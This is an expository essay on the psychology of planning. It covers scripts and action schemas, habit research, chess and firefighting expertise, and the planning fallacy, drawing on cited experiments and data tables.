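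Most likely, episodic memory helps people picture a particular future and use what they know about how one thing leads to another, but they can often reach a reasonable decision without it. But these decisions involved only one or two steps, so we can't infer from them how well someone with amnesia would manage a ten-step plan.

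## Scripts, schemas and habits: plans that are already made

After enough restaurant visits, people know the usual order of events and can use it as a ready-made plan without recalling any particular meal. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson called this kind of knowledge a script in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*.

The table shortens a version of their restaurant script given by Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*.

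| Part of the script | In a restaurant |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waitress, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1: entering | She comes in, chooses a table and sits down |
| Scene 2: ordering | She reads the menu, calls the waitress and orders, and the cook prepares the food |
| Scene 3: eating | The waitress brings the food and the customer eats it |
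| Scene 4: exiting | The waitress brings the bill, and the customer tips, pays the cashier and leaves |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more |

To plan with a script, a person finds one whose usual result matches her goal and then tries to meet its entry conditions. If she is hungry but has no money, she has to solve that problem first. After that she only has to fill in details, such as which dish to order. In the full version, fifteen of the steps belong to the customer. If she had to choose between just two actions at each of them, she would have 32,768 sequences to consider. With the script, she can skip nearly all of them.

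Schank and Abelson distinguished scripts from planning. When no script fits, people fall back on general knowledge about how to reach goals. For example, someone who wants another person's object can ask for it, offer something in exchange or make a threat. People also use this knowledge to understand others. If a hungry woman picks up a restaurant guide, an observer may have no script for this, but can work out that she needs to find a restaurant before she can eat in one. Schank and Abelson thought scripts begin as plans of this kind, which people then use so often that they stop working them out.

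### How much people agree

Bower and his co-authors asked 161 students to list about 20 things people generally do in one of five situations, such as seeing a doctor. The 33 students who were given the restaurant mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four came from just one person. When the researchers split each group in half, the two halves mentioned particular actions about equally often, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.88.

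Any two students' lists could still differ a lot. Only six restaurant actions were in the most popular category (sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving), and an action counted as part of the script if at least a quarter of the students mentioned it. So people seem to share an outline more than a full list. The students also all attended the same university.

People agreed more closely about where one part of an activity ends and the next begins. Thirty students read stories about routine activities and marked any natural divisions. In the restaurant story, 20 of them marked a break just after the customer sat down, and nobody marked one between the waitress arriving and handing over the menu. Bower and colleagues concluded that a script is organised as a goal with subgoals rather than as one long chain of actions.

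### Remembering steps that nobody mentioned

If people have the whole sequence in memory, they might fill in steps that a story leaves out. In another experiment, 18 students read 18 short stories, including one about John's visit to a doctor, and 20 minutes later wrote down what they remembered. When they had read only one story of a given type, 19% of the actions they recalled were in the script but not in the story. The figure rose to 31% when they had also read a similar story, such as one about Bill's visit to a dentist.

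A further 45 students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Sentence | One story of that type | Three stories of that type |
|---|---|---|
| In the story | 5.46 | 5.59 |
| In the script but not in the story | 3.91 | 4.81 |
| False but plausible | 1.71 | 1.86 |

Some of the increase comes from mix-ups between John and Bill. But ratings also rose for steps that no story had mentioned, although the researchers had not balanced the materials for that comparison. Their explanation is that every story about a medical visit activates the same general script, so all of its steps start to feel familiar. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites several other studies in which people recalled or recognised typical actions they had never read about.

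These tests measure memory for stories, so they are only indirect evidence about planning. They make it likely that a whole sequence comes to mind once something calls up the script, but they don't show that people use the sequence when they decide what to do.

### Two levels of control

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed a theory of how people carry out familiar sequences of actions with little thought. Its basic unit is the schema, a stored piece of action such as braking or changing gear. Selecting a high-level schema, such as driving, activates its components. Each component also becomes more active the better its trigger conditions match the situation. Schemas that need the same hand or muscles suppress each other, and a schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this process contention scheduling, and it selects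 actions without comparing possible futures.

The second level is the supervisory attentional system, which affects actions only indirectly, by raising or lowering a schema's activation. Norman and Shallice thought people need it to plan, make decisions, troubleshoot, and carry out actions that are new or poorly learned. People also need it, in their view, when a task is dangerous or difficult, or when they have to resist a strong habit or a temptation.

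One of the two authors reports that he had decided to eat no more of a very rich dessert, lost concentration for a moment, and ate some. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the sight of the dessert gives the eating schema an activation of 7, and that its threshold is 5. While he is paying attention, the supervisory system subtracts 4, which leaves 3, and he doesn't eat. When his attention lapses, the activation returns to 7 and he takes a bite.

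### What happens when supervision fails

Some everyday slips happen when two routines start with the same steps and the wrong one takes over. The psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded mistakes. One man, on his way to the car, stopped to put on his gardening jacket and boots as if he were going to work in the garden. William James had described people who went upstairs to change for dinner and ended up in bed.

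In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) note that the slips in these diaries tend to happen when people are distracted, at points where one routine could turn into another. People usually perform a familiar sequence correctly but in the wrong place, and it tends to be a sequence they perform more often than the one they intended. Norman and Shallice's theory predicts this pattern when supervision lapses but the schemas keep running. The diaries may exaggerate the pattern, though, because people can only record slips they notice, and slips like putting on gardening boots by mistake are easy to notice.

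Damage to the front of the brain may cause a more lasting version of the same problem. In one test, patients must discover a rule for sorting cards, and then the rule changes. Patients with frontal-lobe damage often keep using the old rule even after they are told it is wrong. They also do badly on the Stroop test, in which people must suppress a habitual response, typically by naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Yet they are also unusually easy to distract.

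Norman and Shallice argued that a weak supervisory system would produce both problems. If one schema is much more active than the others, the patient can't hold it back and keeps repeating the same action. If several are about equally active, small changes around her can switch her from one to another. The explanation is simple, but they fitted it to findings that already existed. They also had no separate measure of how active a patient's schemas were, so the theory can't easily predict which problem she will have at a given moment. Shallice's Tower of London tested such patients' planning more directly.

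### Making tea without a plan inside

Norman and Shallice assumed that the brain stores schemas as distinct units. In 1951 Karl Lashley pointed out that a simple chain, in which each action triggers the next, can't explain routine behaviour, because the same action is followed by different ones in different tasks. Someone who has just stirred sugar into her coffee may need to add cream, whereas with tea she may be ready to drink it. She needs some way of keeping track of which task she is doing, and a stored schema would provide one.

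In 2000 Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice built a computer model that did this with an explicit hierarchy. A unit at the top stood for making coffee, units below it for subtasks such as adding sugar, and units at the bottom for simple actions such as picking up a spoon. The model could make coffee. When Cooper and Shallice disturbed it, it made many of the mistakes seen in everyday slips and in patients with action disorganisation syndrome, in which brain damage disrupts everyday tasks.

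Botvinick and Plaut built a network with no units for tasks or subtasks. Its inputs describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, and its output is one of 19 actions. The 50 units between input and output also receive their own activity from the previous step, so they can retain traces of earlier steps. In training, it predicted the next action in correct sequences for making coffee (37 steps in the longest version shown) and tea (20 steps), and a program adjusted its connections to reduce its errors. It then completed 300 test runs without a mistake.

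Adding sugar shows how the network does this. The objects in view and the actions are the same whether it is making tea or coffee, but the pattern of activity in its 50 units differs slightly between the two, and that difference is enough to produce the right next step.

When the researchers added a little random noise to this pattern, the network made slips, mostly at the transitions between subtasks. Its most common slip when making tea was to add cream, as if it were making coffee. The odds of this error were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. With heavy noise, the network behaved more like a patient, doing fragments of tasks without finishing them.

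Botvinick and Plaut's comparison with the older model comes out as follows.

| Finding | Cooper and Shallice's hierarchy | Botvinick and Plaut's network |
|---|---|---|
| Main types of error | Many, but different disturbances for different types | All, from noise alone |
| Repeating a whole subtask after doing others | Only with an extra mechanism | Yes |
| More omissions, as a share of errors, in worse patients | No | Yes |
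| Learning the task | Hierarchy built in by hand | Learned from examples |

They also described a problem for any strict hierarchy. A waiter makes coffee with no sugar for one regular customer, one spoonful for another and two for a third. A single sugar-adding unit can't represent the difference between one spoonful and two, but separate units don't capture how much the routines have in common. The network learned all three versions, using similar internal patterns for the steps they shared.

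The network's errors match patients' errors less closely than the table suggests. At one moderate level of noise, 77% of its errors were omissions, compared with the usual 30% to 40% in patients. A prediction confirmed in people is better evidence for the model. Noise in the middle of a subtask caused more mistakes at the next transition than noise near the end, because the network's internal patterns for "sugar added" and "sugar not added" are most alike halfway through. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) found the same effect when they interrupted people who were repeatedly making coffee.

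Cooper and Shallice replied with further simulations in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* and concluded that explicit schemas and goals do control behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that the critique mostly concerned superficial details of how they had built the network.

*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* makes two objections that are harder to dismiss as details. One is that the network's training is unrealistic. It went through the training set 20,000 times, with eight coffee sequences in each pass, or 160,000 cups in all. A person making three cups a day would need 146 years to make that many. Botvinick and Plaut had anticipated part of this objection, noting that the network got everything right after about half the training, that it began with no knowledge of objects, and that the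 repetition could represent the brain replaying its own memories.

The other objection is that the network can't explain why behaviour is directed at goals. It adds sugar because sugar comes next, and it has no representation of what the sugar is for. If the person drinking the coffee gives up sugar, the network needs more training to leave it out. People seem to manage such changes more easily. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances and made choices that depended on more than which steps usually went together.

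On this point the hierarchical side has the better case, at least for behaviour that people can adjust on the spot. But Botvinick and Plaut showed that a system can follow a long, organised plan even though no part of it contains the plan as a separate structure. So failing to find an explicit plan inside a system is not enough to show that its behaviour is unplanned. This matters for language models, which, like Botvinick and Plaut's network, learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. The network only carried out sequences from its training, however, which is much easier than finding a new one.

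### How much of the day is habit

Estimates of how much people rely on routines depend on what counts as a habit. In diary studies published in 2002, Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy had people report every hour what they were doing and thinking. They counted an action as habitual if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same place, and about 43% of actions qualified. People were often thinking about something else during these actions, which suggests that the actions needed little attention.

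Amanda Rebar, Benjamin Gardner and colleagues reported higher figures in *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025). They sent 105 people in Britain and Australia six prompts a day for a week, asking whether they had started their current activity out of habit and whether they were doing it automatically. People had started 65% of their activities out of habit and were carrying out 88% of them habitually. The two percentages differ because someone may think carefully about whether to go for a run but not about how to run.

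The 2002 study measured repetition in a stable setting, and the 2025 study measured how automatic an action seemed to the person doing it, so the difference between their results doesn't show that life became more habitual. Someone who cooks dinner in the same kitchen every evening but thinks hard about each dish has a habit under the first definition and perhaps not under the second. Neither study tested whether people would have stopped if the result had no longer been worth having. Rebar and her colleagues found that 46% of activities were both started out of habit and in line with what the person intended, so people often intend to do what they do out of habit.

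### Does the outcome still matter?

Psychologists who study animals use a stricter test called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, for example by feeding them to the rat away from the lever and then giving it a drug that makes it ill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn from new ones that they now taste bad. If it presses less, its behaviour was goal-directed, because it depended on the pellets' current value. If it keeps pressing as before, the lever alone triggers the action, and pressing is a habit.

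In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that devaluing the food pellets rats had earned by pressing a lever made them press less if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. Long practice appeared to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

The same effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits by overtraining, two of which tried to repeat Tricomi's result. Their volunteers generally adjusted to the change in value however long they had trained.

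A few days in a laboratory may be too short to build a human habit. The habits may also have formed but been overridden, which is what Norman and Shallice's supervisory system is supposed to do. An experiment published in 2019 by Robert Hardwick and colleagues supports the second explanation. People practised pressing a key for each of several symbols, and then the correct keys for some symbols changed. People pressed the new keys when they had enough time to think, but those who had practised for days often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second.

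This test separates two easily confused questions: whether a plan came from memory, and whether the person still cares where it leads. Suppose the courier who has driven from Paris to London two hundred times hears at breakfast that the London depot has closed. If she stays home, she had been driving a remembered route for a reason, but if she is halfway to Calais before she thinks of the closure, she was driving out of habit.

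## Expert judgement: recognising a good move or searching for one

A courier can drive from Paris to London from memory because the route stays the same. Chess masters and fire commanders face situations that never repeat exactly, yet they often find a good action within seconds. Long experience may let them recognise what to do or make them better at searching for it. Psychologists have tested these explanations mostly on chess players.

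### What a master sees in five seconds

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, ran the experiments in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) between 1938 and 1943. He asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. On the position he used most, five grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 future positions, while five experts, who were strong players but weaker than the grandmasters, mentioned 31. By a later estimate, the grandmasters looked 5.4 plies ahead on average and the experts 4.8. The two groups therefore searched about equally, but the grandmasters chose far better moves, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 0 (a losing move) to 5 (the winning move), while the experts averaged 2.6.

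De Groot thought strong players see more in a position before they start to search. He tested this by showing people a position for a few seconds and then asking them to rebuild it. Only four players took part, including de Groot himself, according to *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), though other researchers have since repeated the general result many times.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested how well a master, a good club player and a beginner could remember chess positions. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions, so the master didn't simply have a better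 memory.

Chase and Simon argued that players remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. If short-term memory has room for about five items and a master can remember 20 pieces, each item must contain about four pieces. To find the chunks, they timed how people placed the pieces. When copying a position in plain view, players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces they had seen in one glance, and usually took longer when they had to look back. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. The master's recall didn't seem to depend on remembering whole games. He recognised four of nine further positions, and recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the others.

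The result for scattered pieces was slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 comparisons and found that the strongest players did better than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's own experiment. The advantage is small, at about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with five on real positions. It fits the theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

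Chunks could help a player choose a move as well as remember a position, if she has learned which moves tend to work with each pattern. A master would need to know many patterns. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, cite one estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 and a later one of 300,000. Both come from computer simulations of the recall test, so they depend on how well the simulations match human memory. For a more direct measure, Chassy and Gobet checked how long players in 76,562 games kept to known openings. With some assumptions about how many alternatives a player must prepare for, they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

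This knowledge can be quite specialised. Chassy and Gobet describe a study in which players were much better at solving problems from openings they normally used than problems from other openings. The difference was equivalent to about 200 Elo points, enough to make a grandmaster outside her speciality play like an ordinary master.

### Commanders at a fire

A chess player can usually take a few minutes over a difficult move, but a fire may get out of control in that time. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options at a time, but the commanders rarely reported comparing options at all.

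Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first matches the scene to a familiar type of situation, so he knows what to expect and a typical action comes to mind. If the match is good, he acts at once. If something about the scene is unusual, he imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. He then goes ahead, adjusts the action, or rejects it and considers the next one that comes to mind.

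One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. He considered four options in less than a minute.

| Option, in the order he thought of it | What he expected | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | It fastens at the front, so the crew would have to turn her over, and fastening it at the back would strain her spine | Reject |
| Standard rescue strap | It also fastens at the front | Reject |
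| The same strap, used differently | He couldn't think of a method simple enough to explain to the crew | Reject |
| Ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder | It fastens from behind with one buckle | Use |

He never compared two options, and he stopped at the first that seemed workable, which was not the best. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

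A commander can also realise that he has misread a situation when it doesn't match his expectations. In another incident, a firefighter sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing what was wrong. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

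Klein and colleagues identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. They classified 127 of these decisions, or 81%, as recognition. Commanders compared options in 18 cases and had to invent an option in 11. Only three decisions involved a reminder of a specific past incident, so these experts, unlike Hammond's cooking program, were mostly not planning from individual cases. Klein and colleagues suggest that hundreds of similar fires had merged into general types in the commanders' memories.

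Recognition was less useful when the commanders lacked relevant experience. A fire at an oil pumping station took a week to bring under control, and nobody in the local crews had seen anything like it. Only 10 of the 22 decisions there came from recognition, and the crews made eight by comparing options, nearly always as a group. One commander recalled that "our heads were like stone" until consultants arrived who had dealt with such fires before.

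The figure of 81% is less reliable than it looks. The commanders were describing past events, and they may not have remembered quick comparisons between two options. The interviewers did ask about deliberate comparisons first, and the commanders insisted that they hadn't made any. But the researchers counted any moment with at least two possible actions as a decision, even if they had to suggest the second action themselves. Some of the 156 decisions may therefore have had only one option that an experienced person would consider. The researchers also didn't formally check whether different people would classify the decisions in the same way. They fairly described the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

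### Evidence that stronger players search more

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in 1985 that de Groot had missed a difference in how stronger and weaker players search. De Groot had tested few players, and his weaker group was about 600 Elo points above the average competitive player. In 1981, Neil Charness had included much weaker players in a study and found that average search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points.

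Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave de Groot's position to 48 Swiss players, with 12 at each of four levels.

| Level | Quality of move (0–5) | First moves considered | Positions imagined | Average depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Experts | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| Class A | 2.3 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 2.5 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

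The results give some support to both sides. Search depth rose by about 0.6 plies per 200 Elo points, close to Charness's figure, though the difference was statistically reliable only between the masters and Class B. The number of positions people imagined did not differ reliably between skill levels. The masters considered about half as many first moves as the Class A players and kept returning to the same ones, which is what we would expect if they recognise early which moves are worth examining.

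Searching deeply is not always a sign of skill. The player who searched the longest line, 23 plies, was a Class A player. Gobet suggests that he couldn't judge the positions he reached and so didn't know when to stop. A player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead in any line. The position is therefore a poor test of how deeply grandmasters can search, because they have little reason to look further.

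Campitelli and Gobet (2004) therefore used more complex positions. Stronger players searched deeper and faster, and some of the strongest players' figures were ten times as high as in earlier studies. Only four players took part (a grandmaster, an international master, an expert and a club player), and each had up to half an hour for each of three positions. The grandmaster's lines averaged 4.8 plies in the first position, 8.5 in the second and 19 in the third, where his longest line reached 39. The club player averaged about three plies in each of the two positions for which his results were usable.

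Four players are too few to show how depth generally increases with skill. The players also knew that the second and third positions each had a single solution, which they wouldn't know in a real game. But the grandmaster's results show that people can search beyond a depth of around five. *Expertise in complex decision making*, a larger study of 22 players by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players.

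### Chess without time to think

Gobet cites two studies in which strong chess players did not become much weaker when they had to move quickly, which suggests that their skill does not depend mainly on long searches. In one, from 1988, players made moves of fairly similar quality whether they had about six seconds per move or more than two minutes. In the other, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, still played at the level of a strong grandmaster when he faced several opponents at once and had much less time for each move.

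Campitelli and Gobet's four players also took a test that gave them ten seconds per problem. The grandmaster found the winning move in 23 of 49 problems, the international master in 18, the expert in four and the club player in two. The large gap between the masters and the others is good evidence that masters recognise good moves. But the grandmaster missed more than half of the winning moves, so recognition often wasn't enough.

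Fast chess doesn't rule out search either. At about 0.8 seconds per imagined position, a player could examine a dozen positions in ten seconds. That would be too few for a beginner who has to try every move, but might be enough for a master who only needs to check two good candidates.

### How recognition and search work together

The two explanations are compatible if players find a few moves by recognition and check them by search. Gobet develops this idea in his template theory. A template is a chunk that has grown through frequent use. It has a fixed core of pieces and slots for details that vary, and it can be linked to likely moves, plans and a judgement of who is winning.

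This knowledge can either increase or reduce search. A player who immediately thinks of plausible moves can follow a line further, while one who immediately knows that a position is good can stop there. Gobet suggests that players learn to recognise plausible moves before they learn to judge positions, so search may increase with skill and then decrease. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, masters imagined an average of 52 positions, compared with only 23 for an international master and a grandmaster. Campitelli and Gobet's grandmaster searched more deeply, which is consistent with this pattern because his positions were harder to judge without working through them.

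Campitelli and Gobet conclude that strong players rely on recognition or search depending on the task. This is consistent with the finding that online players think longer when thinking is more valuable. The fire commanders had little time and mostly familiar problems, so they could rely heavily on recognition. Klein's model still includes some search, since a commander is looking ahead along one branch when they imagine using a harness and see that it will injure the woman.

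Checking matters because the first idea that comes to mind may not be the best. Saariluoma gave chess masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, one familiar and the other shorter. They usually chose the familiar one. This delayed the win by only a few moves, but the same habit could lose a game if the familiar plan had a flaw.

Experts "substitute recognition for search", in VanLehn's phrase, and so avoid much of the search a novice would need, but they still do some. In Gobet's experiment, Elo rating explained 29% of the variation in the quality of players' moves, and still explained 18% after he accounted for how deeply they searched and how many positions they imagined. So the amount of search explains part of strong players' advantage, and something else, probably including recognition, explains the rest. Practice at four-in-a-row likewise made people better at noticing patterns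 and led them to plan further ahead.

Some of what experts retrieve was also first found by search. Chassy and Gobet describe opening knowledge as compiled search, because generations of players worked out the moves that a modern master learns by heart. She can play the first fifteen moves of a game from memory without examining any alternatives. When her opponent makes a move she has never seen, she can still use familiar patterns, but she has to work out whether the move is a mistake.

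## The planning fallacy: optimistic simulation of one's own plans

Experts do well partly because the right memories come to mind on their own. But when people predict how long their own work will take, the relevant memories often don't come to mind, or don't change the prediction. Kahneman and Tversky noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, however often they have missed their own schedules. They called this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report that they published as an article in 1979.

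People commit the planning fallacy when they are confident that a task will go to plan even though they know that similar tasks took longer than they expected. An example is a boatbuilder who knows that all five of her previous boats took longer than she expected, but is confident that the sixth will go to plan. Underestimating the time for her first boat would have been an ordinary mistake, because she had no earlier boats to compare it with.

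A forecaster can look at the project itself or at how similar projects turned out. For example, an editor who wants to know how well a novel will sell can think about its author, style and plot, or check how novels of that kind usually sell. The first approach is now called the inside view, a term that appears in Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and the second is called the outside view.

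Kahneman made the mistake himself while on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel in 1976. The blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints his account from the 1993 paper. After about a year, everyone wrote down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar teams had needed from the same point. The expert said about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team stopped discussing the forecast, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

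People who take the inside view can underestimate how long a project will take even when every step of their plan is sensible. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a building that will be ready on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Suppose ten things could delay it, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. The builder is right to think each one unlikely, but the chance that none of them happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the building will probably be late. Planners sometimes add an allowance for delays, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was usually too small, because people adjust from their first estimate and stop too close to it.

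### Late theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. They also asked for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55.5 days on average.

| Prediction | Days until submission | Share who finished in that time |
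|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer. The last row is the most surprising, because nearly everyone should finish sooner than a true worst-case estimate.

Although students tended to underestimate how long they would take, those who predicted longer times than their classmates still generally took longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

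A thesis is an unusual project, so Buehler and colleagues also asked about ordinary tasks that students meant to finish within a week. Schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and jobs such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. For the schoolwork, students were on average 74% sure of meeting their predictions, and 37% of them did.

### Remembering is not enough

Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud as they made these predictions. Among the 67 students with audible recordings, an average of 71% of thoughts were about how the work would go, as in "I'll start it Tuesday". Only 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% about past projects, nearly all of them successes. Students who finished on time did not mention the past reliably more often than the others, but too few students mentioned it for the comparison to be informative.

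The next experiment tested whether thinking about the past would help. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the experimenters told them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, and also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and wrote a plausible story in which that happened.

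| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past alone made no reliable difference. Connecting it to the present removed the optimism on average, but did not make the predictions more accurate. Some students now expected to finish later than they did, and their errors offset those of students who still expected to finish too early. It is also unclear which part of the exercise removed the optimism. Writing any story in which the work went slowly might have had the same effect, but no group did only that.

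The students may have had some reason to ignore their own history. They remembered finishing assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. With a two-week deadline, that would mean finishing after 12.7 days, but they took 9.1. A prediction based only on that memory would have been too pessimistic by more than three days. The students were right to expect to finish earlier than usual, but they still finished later than they predicted.

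People can also explain away a past failure so that it doesn't affect a new prediction. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from her in-laws. Because they aren't visiting this weekend, she takes home just as much work. When students explained why they had once finished a project late, independent raters judged their reasons to be more temporary and more specific to the project than the reasons they gave for a friend's lateness. But the students chose which failures to describe and may have picked unusual ones.

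### Is it wishful thinking?

People may predict that they will finish early because they want to, or because they want to impress whoever is asking. In the study of everyday tasks, some students knew that the researchers would check their predictions, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. Kahneman and Tversky likewise wrote that the error often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. So the predictions seem sincere, though they may still reflect wishful thinking.

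If wishes affect predictions, people should be less optimistic about somebody else's work. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 new students information about people from the first group in the computer assignment and asked when those people would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days and taken 6.8, so the observers' overestimate of 1.7 days was slightly larger than the others' underestimate of 1.3 days.

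This result fits wishful thinking, but the reason could also be simpler: observers can't easily imagine someone else's week in detail, so they have to use other evidence. Nearly half of them mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the work. Using the record can't be the only difference, though. Observers who saw the person's plans but not her record still predicted 8.0 days, and 59% mentioned things that might go wrong, compared with 10% of the people doing the work. People seem to look for weak points in someone else's plan in a way they don't in their own.

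### Is memory itself wrong?

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argue that people do consult the past when predicting how long a task will take, but underestimate the time because they remember past tasks as having taken less time than they did.

This account and Kahneman and Tversky's make opposite predictions about unfamiliar tasks. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect the outside view most when a project seems unique, so people should be more optimistic about a new task. If false memories cause the optimism, people should be less optimistic about a new task, because they have no memories of it. Evidence from origami favours the memory account. Students who were about to fold three paper rabbits for the first time typically expected to need 20 minutes and took 11. Students who had already folded three tended to underestimate slightly how long the next three would take.

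Short tasks are another exception to the usual optimism. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People overestimated how long tasks under two minutes would take and underestimated the longer ones, and they made the same errors when recalling how long the tasks had taken.

If false memories cause the error, correcting them should reduce it. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had actually taken on an earlier task, such as counting paper or writing an essay, before they predicted the next one. In a third experiment, people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. Buehler and colleagues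 had asked students to recall their past without getting this improvement, so telling people recorded times may help much more than asking them to remember.

Memory bias cannot explain everything. The computer assignment took about an hour, but students in the first group finished it 1.3 days later than they had predicted. Misremembering how long an hour's work takes could not account for that delay, so they must have started later than they intended or stopped for something else. Memory bias can explain why people misjudge how many minutes a job will take, but a missed finishing date has more to do with other events that week. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie accept that underestimation has several causes and that their account can coexist with the older one.

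### Breaking a task into parts

A planner may also leave steps out. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas) describes a 2004 experiment in which Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't naturally divide a task into enough parts.

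Forgetting steps doesn't fully explain why people underestimate how long tasks take, because reminding them of a step sometimes shortens their estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Students gave lower estimates when the question mentioned the italics and bold type, which are quick to add, than when it mentioned no particular step. In another experiment, people estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. Their estimates were longer when the question mentioned taking off jogging clothes, which comes first, than when it mentioned putting on the chosen outfit, which comes last.

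Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people run through the task in their heads, use the step mentioned in the question as a reference point, and imagine what comes after it more thoroughly than what comes before. The lists people wrote afterwards fit this idea. Those reminded of the last step listed about as many activities as the others but allowed less time for each. So the imagined version can be too short even when it contains every step. These were only estimates, however, and a longer estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

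### Railways, roads and opera houses

Large projects have larger overruns. According to Buehler and colleagues, the Sydney Opera House was originally supposed to open in 1963 and cost $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. On average, actual costs exceeded estimates by 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

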